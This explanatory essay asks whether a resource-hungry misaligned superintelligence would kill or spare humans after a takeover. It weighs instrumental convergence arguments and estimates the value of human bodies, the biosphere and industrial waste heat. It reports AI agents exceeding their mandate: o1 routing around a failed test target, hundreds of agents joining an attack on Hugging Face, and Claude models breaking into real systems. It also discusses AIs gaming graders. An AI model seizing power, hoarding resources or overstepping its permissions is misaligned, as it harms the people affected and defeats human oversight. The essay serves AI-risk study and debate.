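# Whether a resource-hungry AI would spare humans

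## The question and the kind of AI it concerns

Whether a very capable AI would leave humans alive is one of the older questions in the study of AI risk. It concerns AI systems that far outperform people, pursue goals their developers never meant to give them, and can no longer be switched off or overruled. Some researchers expect such systems to kill everyone. Others expect many deaths but also survivors, and some think Earth would matter so little to the AIs that people could carry on much as before. Researchers disagree partly about what goals the AIs would have. Much of the rest of the disagreement is about physics and resources, such as how much usable energy Earth holds and what it would take to keep eight billion people alive.

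The best-known statement of the pessimistic view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The chapter existed in draft by August 2006, when no AI could hold a conversation.

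In context, the sentence is about an AI with molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom. Yudkowsky thought such an AI could rearrange the matter of the solar system to suit its goals, without needing robot armies or blackmail. The rearrangement would kill people unless the AI chose among possible arrangements partly by their effects on living things. The AI would be acting without malice or any special interest in humans.

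That is a strong claim, and it depends on several unstated assumptions. The AI must be able to take people apart for their atoms, and it must have a use for more atoms however many it already holds. It must also place no value on those people's survival, or at least value it less than the atoms.

An AI is *misaligned* if its goals differ from what its developers intended. This can happen without anyone intending harm, because developers shape an AI's goals indirectly, through training. A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, including science and engineering. In an *AI takeover*, misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the world. An *indifferent* AI gives no weight either way to whether humans live or die, so an AI that would give up even a trillionth of its wealth to keep people alive is not indifferent. Whether real AIs would care even that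 much is a separate dispute. A *resource-hungry* AI could always achieve its goals slightly better with a little more matter, energy or time. Most of the argument below is about whether to expect resource-hungry AIs.

### Why many goals call for more resources

Suppose an AI's only goal is that as many paperclips as possible should exist. It needs wire, so it has a use for mines, smelters and the electricity to run them. It also needs computers to plan the work, and more computers to plan it better. Fewer paperclips will exist if somebody destroys the AI, so it has reason to make spare copies of itself and build defences. All of these are means to the goal rather than part of it, and an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have reason to acquire them too.

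The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals and acquire resources. These are "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so the argument allows for AIs designed to counteract them. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro argued that when somebody else already holds the resources, an AI would have reason to use means ranging from trade to manipulation, theft and murder.

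The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the same idea more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an AI that wants paperclips could become superintelligent and still want them. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom disliked calling these aims "drives" because the word suggests an urge, whereas people can share a reason to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

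Bostrom argues that an AI would keep acquiring resources past a comfortable amount because mature technology can turn matter and energy into almost anything. There is nearly always another use for them, such as faster thinking, backups or thicker defences. This holds even for an AI that has already won and has nobody to impress, although people pile up wealth largely to impress others. Acquiring resources also takes little effort, since the AI has to launch only one self-replicating space probe and the copies then gather what they need. Even an AI that cared only about what happens inside one small volume of space could use the rest of the cosmos to guard that volume and to compute better plans for it. Discounting the future would not stop it either. Resources from a probe sent in a hundred million years would be worth almost nothing today, but the resources needed to send it would be discounted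 by the same factor.

Bostrom qualified his argument in ways that later retellings often omit. An agent that lacks the technology to expand easily may not find further acquisition worth the effort. Bostrom also thinks nobody yet fully understands the strategic reasons that apply to an agent facing rivals of similar strength.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, both then working with MIRI, turned the argument into a small mathematical model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions numbered 1 to $n$, where region $i$ is in some state $s_i$. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region. Some actions require resources and some produce them. The agent scores the final outcome by a sum over regions,

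$$U(s_1,\dots,s_n)=U_1(s_1)+\dots+U_n(s_n),$$

and follows whichever feasible plan scores highest. Indifference now has an exact meaning: the agent is indifferent to region $i$ if $U_i$ is constant, so that nothing happening there changes the score.

Let region $i$ be the one where humans live. Suppose the agent has what the paper calls a "cheap lunch" there, a plan that replaces the resources it uses and yields more, as a solar panel can generate more energy than it took to make. Take any overall plan under which the agent extracts nothing from region $i$. If the cheap lunch needs only resources that this plan leaves idle elsewhere, the agent can add it without losing anything, and the agent gains if the extra resources make a better action possible in some other region.

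Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the theorems are not difficult, but the model shows clearly where the conclusion comes from. The first step shows only that exploiting the human region scores *no worse* than leaving it alone. To conclude that the agent would actually seize the region's resources, the model must also assume that the agent has an unmet use for resources somewhere, which is the assumption of resource hunger again. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge that the division into independent regions is artificial.

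### Would a real AI be that hungry?

So the premise needs its own support. Bostrom gives an example in which an AI with a modest goal still keeps acquiring resources. The AI's goal is to make 32 paperclips, and the outcome is worth 1 if they exist and 0 if they don't. An AI that maximises expected value will therefore maximise the probability that it has succeeded. Even when it has made the paperclips and is 99.9999% sure of the count, another inspection would raise that probability slightly, and a better instrument would then raise it by a smaller amount. The probability never quite reaches 1, and nothing else the AI could do is worth anything to it, so it keeps acquiring resources to continue checking.

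Bostrom's example assumes that the agent loses nothing it cares about by continuing to check. If the same AI had even a slight preference against further checking, it would eventually stop. The example is therefore a warning about strict maximisers with no other goals, and whether training produces such AIs is an empirical question.

Yudkowsky thinks training makes AIs more persistent. His main example in MIRI's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* is o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason through hard questions. During a security test, the program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, and the model found another route to the answer. Yudkowsky attributes this to OpenAI having reinforced chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers, since such chains are full of noticing errors, backing up and trying something else. In his view,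 these habits are a form of persistence, and training an AI on harder problems produces more of them by default.

The chess program Stockfish is a second example. It fights for every pawn, without passion, because doing so is part of searching well for wins. One could build a Stockfish that gives away a pawn when its calculations show that it will win, but that would take extra machinery.

Yudkowsky also argues that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and never bothered anyone, its developer would write it off and build another. Easygoing AIs may well exist, but whether humans are spared depends on the most resource-hungry AI that somebody builds. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat this argument in the online resources to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where *Can we just make it lazy?* adds that users would not want a lazy AI.

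All of this is decent evidence for persistence at a task, but weaker evidence for hunger for resources. Stockfish, for example, contests every pawn but seeks nothing more once the game ends. Yudkowsky argues that training could still produce hunger, because a goal that ranges over everything the AI knows about the world is simpler than the same goal with added limits on space, time and effort. If training leaves an AI with a hundred goals, probably at least one lacks such limits, and the AI could always do a little better on that goal with a little more energy, even if the other ninety-nine were fully satisfied. This is plausible, but it depends on a guess about which goals count as simple in training, and nobody has a good way to check that guess for systems much stronger than today's.

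Yudkowsky argues that even an AI that really does have enough may not stay content. Suppose it accepts any plan that scores above some threshold. One such plan is to build a second AI that maximises the score without limit, and that may be the easiest. The first AI could also rewrite its own code to become a maximiser itself.

As stated, the argument shows that a contented AI could build a hungry successor, but not why it would. Many other plans would also meet the threshold, and an AI that understood the risk of a successor with slightly different goals might prefer one of those. Yudkowsky himself says only that it "might" build such a successor. The argument does undermine the hope that contentment is safe, because limiting what an AI itself pursues does not limit what it sets in motion. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, also among the book's resources, Yudkowsky and Soares say that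 these examples simplify a deeper reason, which is that an instruction to push the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than an instruction to push a little, not too much, and build nothing that pushes harder. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, they add that an AI content with one galaxy may still want the one humans live in, or may fear that humans will build a rival to it.

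The opposing case begins with doubts about the convergence thesis. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to work out what an agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. Gallow found that such an agent would be biased toward some choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve its present desires, but would be no more likely than not to acquire resources. Critics replied that the models include no action like acquiring resources now to use later, which is the mechanism Bostrom described. They seem right about the mechanism, but Gallow's result still counts against assuming that any given agent will do something because it is useful for many goals. Some goals plainly favor not acquiring resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

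A more practical objection concerns the goals that present training seems likely to produce. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argue in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* that an AI might come to want something like a high score from whatever grades its work, which a developer could grant at almost no cost. Such an AI is misaligned and may cheat, but its wants are immediate and easily met. Other AIs might have a mix of habits learned from human text, including the habit of doing just enough. However, the researchers say that satisfying cheap preferences will not scale indefinitely as AIs grow stronger. The example of the 32 paperclips suggests one reason to worry: an AI that wants its score to stay high has a use for defences.

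Incidents in 2026 provided evidence for both sides. The evaluation group METR found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how a test was scoring them. In September, Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems while trying to finish security exercises. The models were persistent, but each time their aim was tied to the assigned test. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond it, and one of its models stopped when it realised that the target was real. METR also wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026), published shortly before the Hugging Face attack, that it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

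It is unclear how much comfort to take from that. Yudkowsky's essay describes an unambitious friend who seems to have no wish to run the universe, but whose lack of interest is untested because nobody has ever offered it. The same applies to AI agents that have only ever been given a test to pass. Resource hunger in very capable AIs is best treated as a real possibility that there are reasons to expect but that has not been demonstrated.

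### Can, has a reason to, has no better reason not to

Even if an AI is hungry for resources, it doesn't follow that everyone dies. People on both sides of the debate tend to treat three separate claims as one: that the AI can kill everyone, that it has a reason to, and that it has no stronger reason not to.

A takeover would mostly satisfy the first condition, though controlling the world is easier than finding every person in it. The second condition is very easy to satisfy because any gain is enough, however small. Bostrom notes two sources of gain when he writes that humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms is an argument that the second condition holds.

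Nearly all the difficulty is in the third. Let $g$ be what the AI would gain by using the matter, land and light that keep humans alive, minus the trouble of taking them, and let $b$ be everything it gains by leaving humans alone. It spares them if $b > g$, and both may be tiny compared with its total wealth. Indifference removes only one part of $b$, any value the AI places on human lives for their own sake. An indifferent AI might still keep humans because they do useful work or because somebody else pays it to. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades with others as long as trade brings in more than force would.

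The early critics listed by Benson-Tilsen and Soares disputed different claims. Frank Tipler held that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will simply leave humanity alone. He was disputing the second claim, but his argument fails as it stands because a small gain is still a gain. Yudkowsky later made the same point with a calculation about sunlight. Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall disputed the third claim, arguing that cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal, so intelligent systems would have reason to behave ethically. Abundance is relevant to their argument because if an AI loses very little by sparing people, even a slight reason to spare them is enough to outweigh the loss.

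The values of $g$ and $b$ depend on three details that the sentence about atoms leaves out. The first is *who* would die. An AI that keeps ten thousand people in a sealed habitat has not killed everyone, and one that ruins the climate by accident may kill most people without targeting anyone. The second is *where* the AI would get its matter and energy, since human bodies, Earth's crust, the Sun and other stars differ enormously in what they contain and how soon an AI could reach them. The third is *how* it would use humans or their surroundings. It might use them as material, land to build on, workers or something to trade. It might also have no use for them, and people would die because it had taken the warmth and light they needed to live.

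## Human bodies as raw material

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms is a claim about human bodies, and it is easy to check how much those bodies would be worth. Take 7.5 billion people at 70 kg each, which comes to $5.25\times10^{11}$ kg. The planets of the solar system weigh about $2.6\times10^{27}$ kg between them, most of it in Jupiter. Humanity's share is

$$\frac{5.25\times10^{11}}{2.6\times10^{27}}\approx 2\times10^{-16},$$

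or two parts in ten million billion. (The figure sometimes appears online with a zero too many, as 0.00000000000000002, which is ten times too small.)

Those inputs need updating. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations projection of 8.30 billion people for July 2026, and the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion. The average weight of 70 kg is too high because many people are children. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 54 kg. At that weight, 8.3 billion people have a total mass of $4.5\times10^{11}$ kg, and the share is $1.7\times10^{-16}$, slightly lower than before despite the larger population. Everyone alive would fit into a cube about 770 metres on a side if packed without gaps.

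This calculation makes some large simplifications. It counts only atoms, leaving out energy and anything an AI might learn from people. It also treats every kilogram as equally valuable, whether it is Jupiter's hydrogen or human tissue. It assumes that the AI can take planets apart but stays inside the solar system, where it might want all the matter to build ships for the nearest stars. The human share would be even smaller if the AI reached other stars, or if the calculation included the Sun, which weighs about 740 times as much as all the planets. A space station that housed all of humanity and weighed a thousand times as much as its occupants would take only about $2\times10^{-13}$ of the planets' mass.

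The weakest of these assumptions is that all kilograms are equal.

### Is flesh a better ore than rock?

For an AI that has just taken over, the usefulness of matter depends on where it is and what it is made of. Jupiter is more than 500 million kilometres away, and its strong gravity makes its hydrogen and helium hard to extract. Human bodies are on Earth's surface, where the AI's first factories would be, and they are rich in carbon, which is very useful for building small, strong machines. Human atoms could therefore matter to an AI in its first months even if they are negligible a century later.

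Living matter supplies both the carbon and the power that tiny self-copying machines would need, and almost no other natural material does. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how fast such machines could consume all life on Earth. Carbon makes up about 23% of living matter by weight but only about 0.03% of the rock in Earth's crust. Rock also contains very little fuel. The natural radioactivity in a cubic metre of it gives off less than a millionth of a watt, whereas the nanomachine designs Freitas considered need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre.

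This objection defeats the assumption that all kilograms of matter are equally useful, but it doesn't single out humans, because they contain so little of the available carbon. The table compares the main stores in gigatonnes (billions of tonnes) of carbon. The figures for living things come from *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), and the rest come from Freitas. His figure for the air needs to be raised by about half because he treated a concentration by volume as one by weight.

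| Where the carbon is | Gigatonnes of carbon | Multiple of the carbon in human bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | 0.06 | 1 |
| Livestock | 0.1 | about 2 |
| All living things | 550 | about 9,000 |
| Air | about 800 | about 13,000 |
| Coal | 10,000–20,000 | 170,000–330,000 |
| Seawater | 38,000 | about 630,000 |
| Rock, mostly carbonates | about 10 million | about 170 million |

The figure for human bodies may be too low. At 23% carbon, today's total human body weight contains 0.1 gigatonnes of carbon, but the difference is not important.

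The carbon in air, seawater and carbonate rock is already bound to oxygen, so an AI would have to spend energy to make anything out of it. The carbon in a body still holds chemical energy, so the fairer comparison is with other carbon that does too. Plants alone hold 450 gigatonnes of it, about 7,500 times as much as people do, and coal holds far more. An AI looking specifically for meat would also do better with domesticated mammals than with people. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) puts the combined weight of the two groups at about 1,100 million tonnes. The animals weigh about one and a half times as much as the people, and many of them are already in pens.

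Human bodies also don't contain an ideal mix of elements for these machines. The designs Freitas examined contain up to 8% sulfur, while a human body is about 0.2% sulfur. To build one kilogram of such a machine with 8% sulfur, an AI would have to process about 40 kg of human bodies or get sulfur from somewhere else. Nitrogen is scarce in rock and fairly plentiful in bodies, but air is mostly nitrogen.

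An early AI that wanted organic matter would therefore start with forests, crops and coal. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the world's crops contain about 10 gigatonnes of carbon, well over a hundred times as much as all living people. If an AI harvested those crops, most of humanity would starve before it had any reason to collect human bodies.

### The energy in bodies and in everything else alive

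Bodies are also fuel. *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic* lists the fat and protein in each part of an average 66 kg man, with a total of about 143,800 kilocalories, or 0.60 gigajoules (GJ). Scaled down to the average person's 54 kg, this is 0.49 GJ. For 8.3 billion people,

$$8.3\times10^{9}\times 0.49\times10^{9}\ \text{J}\approx 4.1\times10^{18}\ \text{J}.$$

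Burning a body would release a little more energy than its food calorie count, which excludes some energy that digestion can't extract. A generous estimate of 0.7 GJ per person would bring the total to $5.8\times10^{18}$ J.

Sunlight reaches Earth at about $1.75\times10^{17}$ watts, which delivers the energy of all human bodies in 23 seconds, or in 33 seconds on the generous figure. Human energy use is much smaller, so the energy in bodies would meet it for longer. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that transport uses about 4,000 gigawatts, roughly a third of the world's final energy consumption, which implies a total of about 12,000 gigawatts. At that rate, the energy in all human bodies would last four days, or under six on the generous figure.

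This suggests that an early AI would gain far more energy by taking what people consume than by using their bodies. If it took over the world's mines, power stations and oil wells and ended all human use of their output, it would gain as much energy every four days as it could get in total by burning everyone. Even from food alone, a person who eats 2,200 kilocalories a day takes in as much energy as their body contains in less than two months.

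Dry wood holds about 19 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram and is about half carbon, so plants hold about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon. Applying that figure to all 550 gigatonnes of carbon in living things gives about $2.1\times10^{22}$ J. Freitas's total of about $10^{23}$ J is several times higher, partly because he started from twice as much carbon and partly because he assumed that living matter, including its water, holds as much energy per kilogram as dry wood.

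Even the lower total equals about 55 years of present world energy use. *Human Domination of the Biosphere* (2015) compares this store, together with fossil fuels, to a battery that sunlight charged and humans are now draining. An AI with an industry no bigger than today's would have an obvious use for that energy. But sunlight delivers the same $2.1\times10^{22}$ J to the planet in about a day and a half, so the living world's value to an AI depends almost entirely on how much sunlight the AI can already collect.

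### Soares's test

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares rejects the argument that an AI would ignore Earth and mine asteroids because Earth has so little of the universe's energy. He replies that an AI completely indifferent to humans can harvest both the biosphere and the Sun, and that it will harvest the biosphere as long as there is "more energy available in the biosphere than it takes to access that energy", even if that energy is a tiny fraction of the total.

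In support, Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he has not done the calculation for years. His figure is about right for land. Freitas estimates that a square metre of land holds about 10 kg of living matter, with about 10 MJ recoverable from each kilogram, or 100 MJ in total. He puts sunlight at no more than about 10 MJ per square metre over an eight-hour day. The newer census gives nearly the same result, since 470 gigatonnes of carbon spread over the continents is about 3.2 kg of carbon per square metre, or 120 MJ.

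For the whole globe the ratio is much lower, because the sea covers 71% of the surface and contains only about 6 of the 550 gigatonnes. Averaged over land and sea, all life holds about 41 MJ per square metre. Sunlight brings about 30 MJ per square metre each day to the top of the atmosphere and perhaps half of that to the ground, so the biosphere holds as much energy as one and a half to three days of sunlight. Soares's argument still holds, since an AI could leave the open ocean alone. But the biosphere can be burned only once, so even on land, solar collectors of similar efficiency would produce more energy in under two weeks than burning all the life there. Burning it would therefore mainly help an AI that has not yet built collectors.

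A human body also passes the test, at least on energy alone. Somewhat more than half of the body is water, and boiling that off takes about 0.08 GJ, a sixth of the energy the body contains. That leaves enough energy to collect the body.

However, the test leaves out what else the machines could be doing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem requires that the extra harvest use only resources the AI would otherwise leave idle. Early in an expansion, when organic matter is most valuable, nothing useful is likely to be idle. A robot gathering bodies could instead fell trees, dig coal or build more robots, and nearly all of those jobs would yield more. People can also hide or fight back, so this is when targeting them makes the least sense. Later, when there are enough machines that some would otherwise sit idle, bodies may well be worth collecting, but by then they amount to $1.7\times10^{-16}$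 of the planets' mass.

Could the later, tiny gain still matter to an AI? Soares thinks so, because a slightly faster start means more galaxies reached before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. One can put a rough number on this. Suppose the AI needs 30 years, or about $10^9$ seconds, to turn the planets into spaceships, and that going without human bodies delays it in proportion to their mass. The delay is $1.7\times10^{-7}$ seconds, in which light travels about 50 metres. Suppose also that the AI can eventually reach $10^{24}$ stars, out to a distance of $10^{18}$ light-seconds. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the fraction lost is about

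$$\frac{3\times1.7\times10^{-7}}{10^{18}}\approx5\times10^{-25},$$

which comes to about half a star. Half a star is vastly more matter than all the human bodies there have ever been.

That number deserves little weight because it assumes that the AI would delay its departure until it had the last few hundred million tonnes. A first wave of self-copying probes might need almost none of the solar system's mass. The reasoning is still sound for an AI that adds up gains over the whole reachable universe and cares about nothing else.

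The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to the essay, did not dispute that logic but objected that Soares had left out the quantities. Christiano guessed that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by something like one part in a billion to one part in a trillion, mostly because the AI would no longer have to keep Earth livable. Burning the biosphere would speed up an AI's development slightly, but he called the effect "a rounding error" by comparison. That seems right for an AI that can quickly build its own power supply. It is less clear for one limited for years to roughly the energy humans use today, since 55 years' worth of fuel would matter to it. Even then, the valuable fuel would be the forests, not human bodies.

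### Machines that eat living things

The discussion so far assumes that the AI chooses what to harvest. It would no longer choose if its machines built copies of themselves out of whatever living matter they touched. Machinery would then stop being scarce, because the harvested matter would become more machinery, and people would die along with other living things. This scenario is close to the setting of Yudkowsky's original sentence.

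The engineer Eric Drexler warned of runaway self-copying machines in his book *Engines of Creation*, and the idea became known as "gray goo". Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, preferred the term *ecophagy*, the eating of an ecosystem. He began with an upper limit on speed. If a population of machines starts with mass $M_0$ and grows exponentially with a characteristic copying time $\tau$, it reaches mass $M$ after

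$$t=\tau\,\ln\frac{M}{M_0}.$$

Freitas estimated that the simplest such machine would need about 70 million atoms, which weigh $1.7\times10^{-18}$ kg, and that it might copy itself in about 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. He set the final mass of the machines at $1.2\times10^{15}$ kg, roughly the amount of carbon he thought life contains. The natural logarithm of the ratio of final to starting mass is about 76, so one machine and its copies could in principle consume the biosphere in 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

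Nearly everything else in the paper is a reason the real process would take longer. Machines drifting on the wind from a single place would need about a month to cover the planet, though an AI could cut this to 40 minutes by releasing them in a million places. Shortages of some elements, especially sulfur, would slow the copying. Energy is a harder limit. Building a kilogram of diamond-like machinery would dissipate about 100 MJ with the methods Freitas thought likely, and a kilogram of dry wood supplies 19 MJ, so the machines would have to burn more than five kilograms of wood for each kilogram they built. Freitas concluded that they might be unable to finish on chemical energy alone. They would also give off heat, and to keep it from warming the planet by more than about 4°C, they would have to take about 20 months to consume everything.

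Freitas drew a fairly hopeful conclusion, because slow consumption gives people time to detect the machines and destroy them with defensive robots. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* repeats his view that such defences should be feasible but would take a great deal of effort. After an AI takeover, however, no human agency would be left to run them, so being consumed over 20 months would be little better for people than being consumed in two hours. Freitas also thought such machines were highly unlikely to arise by accident, but that doesn't protect people from an AI that designs them on purpose.

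The more basic doubt is whether anyone could build these machines. Nobody has, and Freitas stressed how difficult the design would be. The computer scientist Hal Finney, an early critic, thanked Freitas in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) for bringing "hard numbers" to a debate that had mostly lacked them, but had several concerns. Two days later he questioned one type of machine, which would float and live on sunlight and air. It would have to be made entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which Finney found "pretty questionable" because most of the larger designs at the time also needed heavier elements. Freitas had conceded that this would be very difficult. The objection is weaker against machines that live on plants and soil, which contain the other elements.

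A broader argument starts from the fact that no microbe can digest everything, even though bacteria and viruses have competed for food for billions of years and the ability would have been an enormous advantage. Real bacteria can digest only certain kinds of matter, and only within narrow ranges of temperature and acidity, which suggests that chemistry makes eating everything hard and would do the same for artificial machines. The usual reply is that evolution never produced guns either, though large animals would have benefited just as much from them. Invasive species also show that there are ways of surviving in an environment that the local organisms had failed to find.

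Neither side can settle this by analogy with bacteria. Bacteria are self-copying machines that live on organic matter, so such machines are physically possible. The claim that a machine could live on *all* organic matter and outcompete existing life is much stronger, and the estimates behind it come from designs no one has built. The two-hour figure is best treated as a limit on what is conceivable, and the argument that an AI would kill everyone shouldn't depend on it.

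An AI with chainsaws and trucks would have to do extra work to collect people. If its machines consumed everything alive, however, the extra work would lie in sparing people, because the machines would have to recognise humans and stop, and also leave them something to eat. The extra design work might be very small for a superintelligence, but a completely indifferent one would have no reason to do it.

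### How far the atoms argument goes

The argument from atoms gives a resource-hungry AI that is indifferent to humans a reason to use their bodies once it has spare machines, or machines that build copies of themselves from the material they consume.

Human bodies are such a small share of the planets' mass that their material is a weak reason to kill people. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year in total. On the same scale, the human share of the planets' mass is worth less than two cents a year. Nearly any benefit from leaving people alone, or nearly any dislike of killing them, would outweigh that gain.

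Yudkowsky and Soares now usually make a broader claim. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from the online resources for their book, they write that the most likely outcome is that the AI "consumes the Earth for resources", wiping out humanity in the process. Another of those pages, *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, lists the uses for these resources as building more computers, cooling them, and launching probes to collect still more. This claim depends on what the AI would do to the land, air and sunlight that people need, not on the value of human bodies, since Earth weighs about 13 trillion times as much as the people on it.

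## Factories on Earth and their waste heat

An AI that had no use for human bodies could still kill nearly everyone by building on the places where people live and grow food. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to how people treat orangutans. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) presents the comparison, most people bear orangutans no ill will and would like them to thrive, but people clear the forests because they want the land.

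*Industrial expansion* is the fast growth of AI-run mines, factories, power plants and computers after a takeover. In the essay *the industrial explosion*, this growth comes from robot factories that build more and better robot factories. People would have strong reasons to start this process, since cheap robot labour could relieve hunger and disease, so an AI that seized power might find much of the machinery already running. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which the AI covers Earth with power plants and solar panels and then launches space probes.

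Nearly all the energy such machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it to space. This limits how much industry the planet can hold while staying cool enough for people to survive. A short physics calculation gives a rough value for the limit.

### Ten doublings

Sunlight reaches Earth at 1,361 watts per square metre. The planet intercepts it over a disc of area $\pi R^2$ but has a surface of $4\pi R^2$, so the average is a quarter of that, or 340 W per square metre. Earth reflects about 31% of this back to space, and the remaining 235 W per square metre warms the planet.

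At a steady temperature, Earth must radiate as much as it absorbs. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a surface at absolute temperature $T$ radiates $\sigma T^4$ per square metre, where $\sigma=5.67\times10^{-8}$. Without a greenhouse effect, Earth's temperature would therefore be

$$T=\left(\frac{235}{5.67\times10^{-8}}\right)^{1/4}\approx 254\ \text{K},$$

or −19°C. The real average is about 288 K (15°C), because greenhouse gases let only about 60% of the surface's radiation escape. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write that fraction as $\tau$ and add the heat from industry, $Q$:

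$$235+Q=\tau\sigma T^4.$$

Dividing this by the same equation with $Q=0$ removes $\tau$ and leaves

$$T=288\ \text{K}\times\left(1+\frac{Q}{235}\right)^{1/4}.$$

Earth's absolute temperature rises with the fourth root of the total power from sunlight and industry. Doubling the temperature would take sixteen times the heat, but people live within a narrow band of temperatures. Adding 18% more heat is enough to cause 12 K of warming, a rise of only 4% in absolute temperature.

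The world now uses energy at a rate of about 19 terawatts (TW), including both the 12 TW that reaches users and what power stations and engines waste. Spread over Earth's surface, that is 0.04 W per square metre, which warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the atmosphere trap about 2.7 W per square metre, about seventy times as much.

With a thousand times today's industry, $Q$ is 37 W per square metre and the formula gives about 11 K of warming. (It gives just under 10 K if the starting temperature is 254 K, which assumes no greenhouse effect.) Neither figure includes feedbacks such as extra water vapour or methane from thawing ground, so both are probably too low. Balbi and Lingam tested their formula against climate simulations of the heat that industry in the United States and western Europe might release by 2100. The formula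 gave 0.36 K of warming, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K.

One modelling study found that rapid warming of 6 K might be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. Another estimated that large parts of Earth would become too hot for humans and most other mammals at about 12 K of warming. Some cool regions would remain, so 12 K would not necessarily cause human extinction, but it would ruin most of the farming that people depend on.

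### When the heat can no longer get out

The formula assumes that a hotter Earth always radiates more. That stops being true once the air holds enough water vapour.

Goldblatt and Watson (2012) explain in *The Runaway Greenhouse* why Earth can shed only about 300 W per square metre once its air is mostly steam. Water vapour absorbs heat radiation from below, so the radiation that escapes to space comes from a layer high in the atmosphere. The physics of condensing water sets that layer's temperature, which stays the same even as the sea warms and adds more vapour beneath it. If Earth takes in more than 300 W per square metre, the oceans evaporate and the surface keeps heating until it reaches about 1,400 K, when it glows at wavelengths short enough to pass through steam.

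Carbon dioxide almost certainly can't cause a runaway greenhouse by itself because, unlike factories, it doesn't increase the amount of heat that Earth must shed. The closest natural parallel to an Earth heated by factories is a planet whose interior heats up as its star's gravity squeezes and stretches it. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (Kane and Miles, 2026) adds that internal heat to the starlight and treats 295 W per square metre as the runaway limit. It identifies two planets, TOI-6716 b and TOI-912 b, that may exceed the limit on internal heat alone.

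*Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) lists the limit as 293 and 276 W per square metre in two models of a pure steam atmosphere, and an older calculation gave 310. Subtracting the 235 W of absorbed sunlight leaves room for 41 to 75 W of industrial heat per square metre, or roughly 1,100 to 2,000 times today's energy use. Kane and Miles's figure leaves room for 60 W.

| Level of industry | Power (TW) | Waste heat (W/m²) | Doublings from today | Warming by the formula |
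|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 19 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.01 K |
| Possible collapse of biodiversity | 10,000 | 20 | 9.1 | 6 K |
| A thousand times today | 19,000 | 37 | 10.0 | 11 K |
| Large regions too hot for most mammals | 21,000 | 42 | 10.1 | 12 K |
| Runaway greenhouse | 31,000 | 60 | 10.7 | formula no longer applies |

The last row may well be too generous, because it assumes that Earth goes on reflecting 31% of its sunlight. A warmer, wetter atmosphere absorbs more of it, at least at first. Leconte and colleagues used a three-dimensional climate model in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013) and found that a runaway begins when average incoming sunlight reaches about 375 W per square metre, compared with 340 now. At today's reflectivity, Earth would then be absorbing only 24 W per square metre more than it does now. If factory heat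 has the same effect as absorbed sunlight, 650 times today's industry would be enough to start a runaway, and industry would reach that size after 9.3 doublings. Clouds could move the threshold either way, and Goldblatt and Watson say that nobody knows how clouds would behave in such a climate.

This uncertainty hardly matters for an industry that keeps doubling. Less than two doublings separate ecological collapse from a runaway greenhouse, and an industry can go from harmless to lethal within two doublings.

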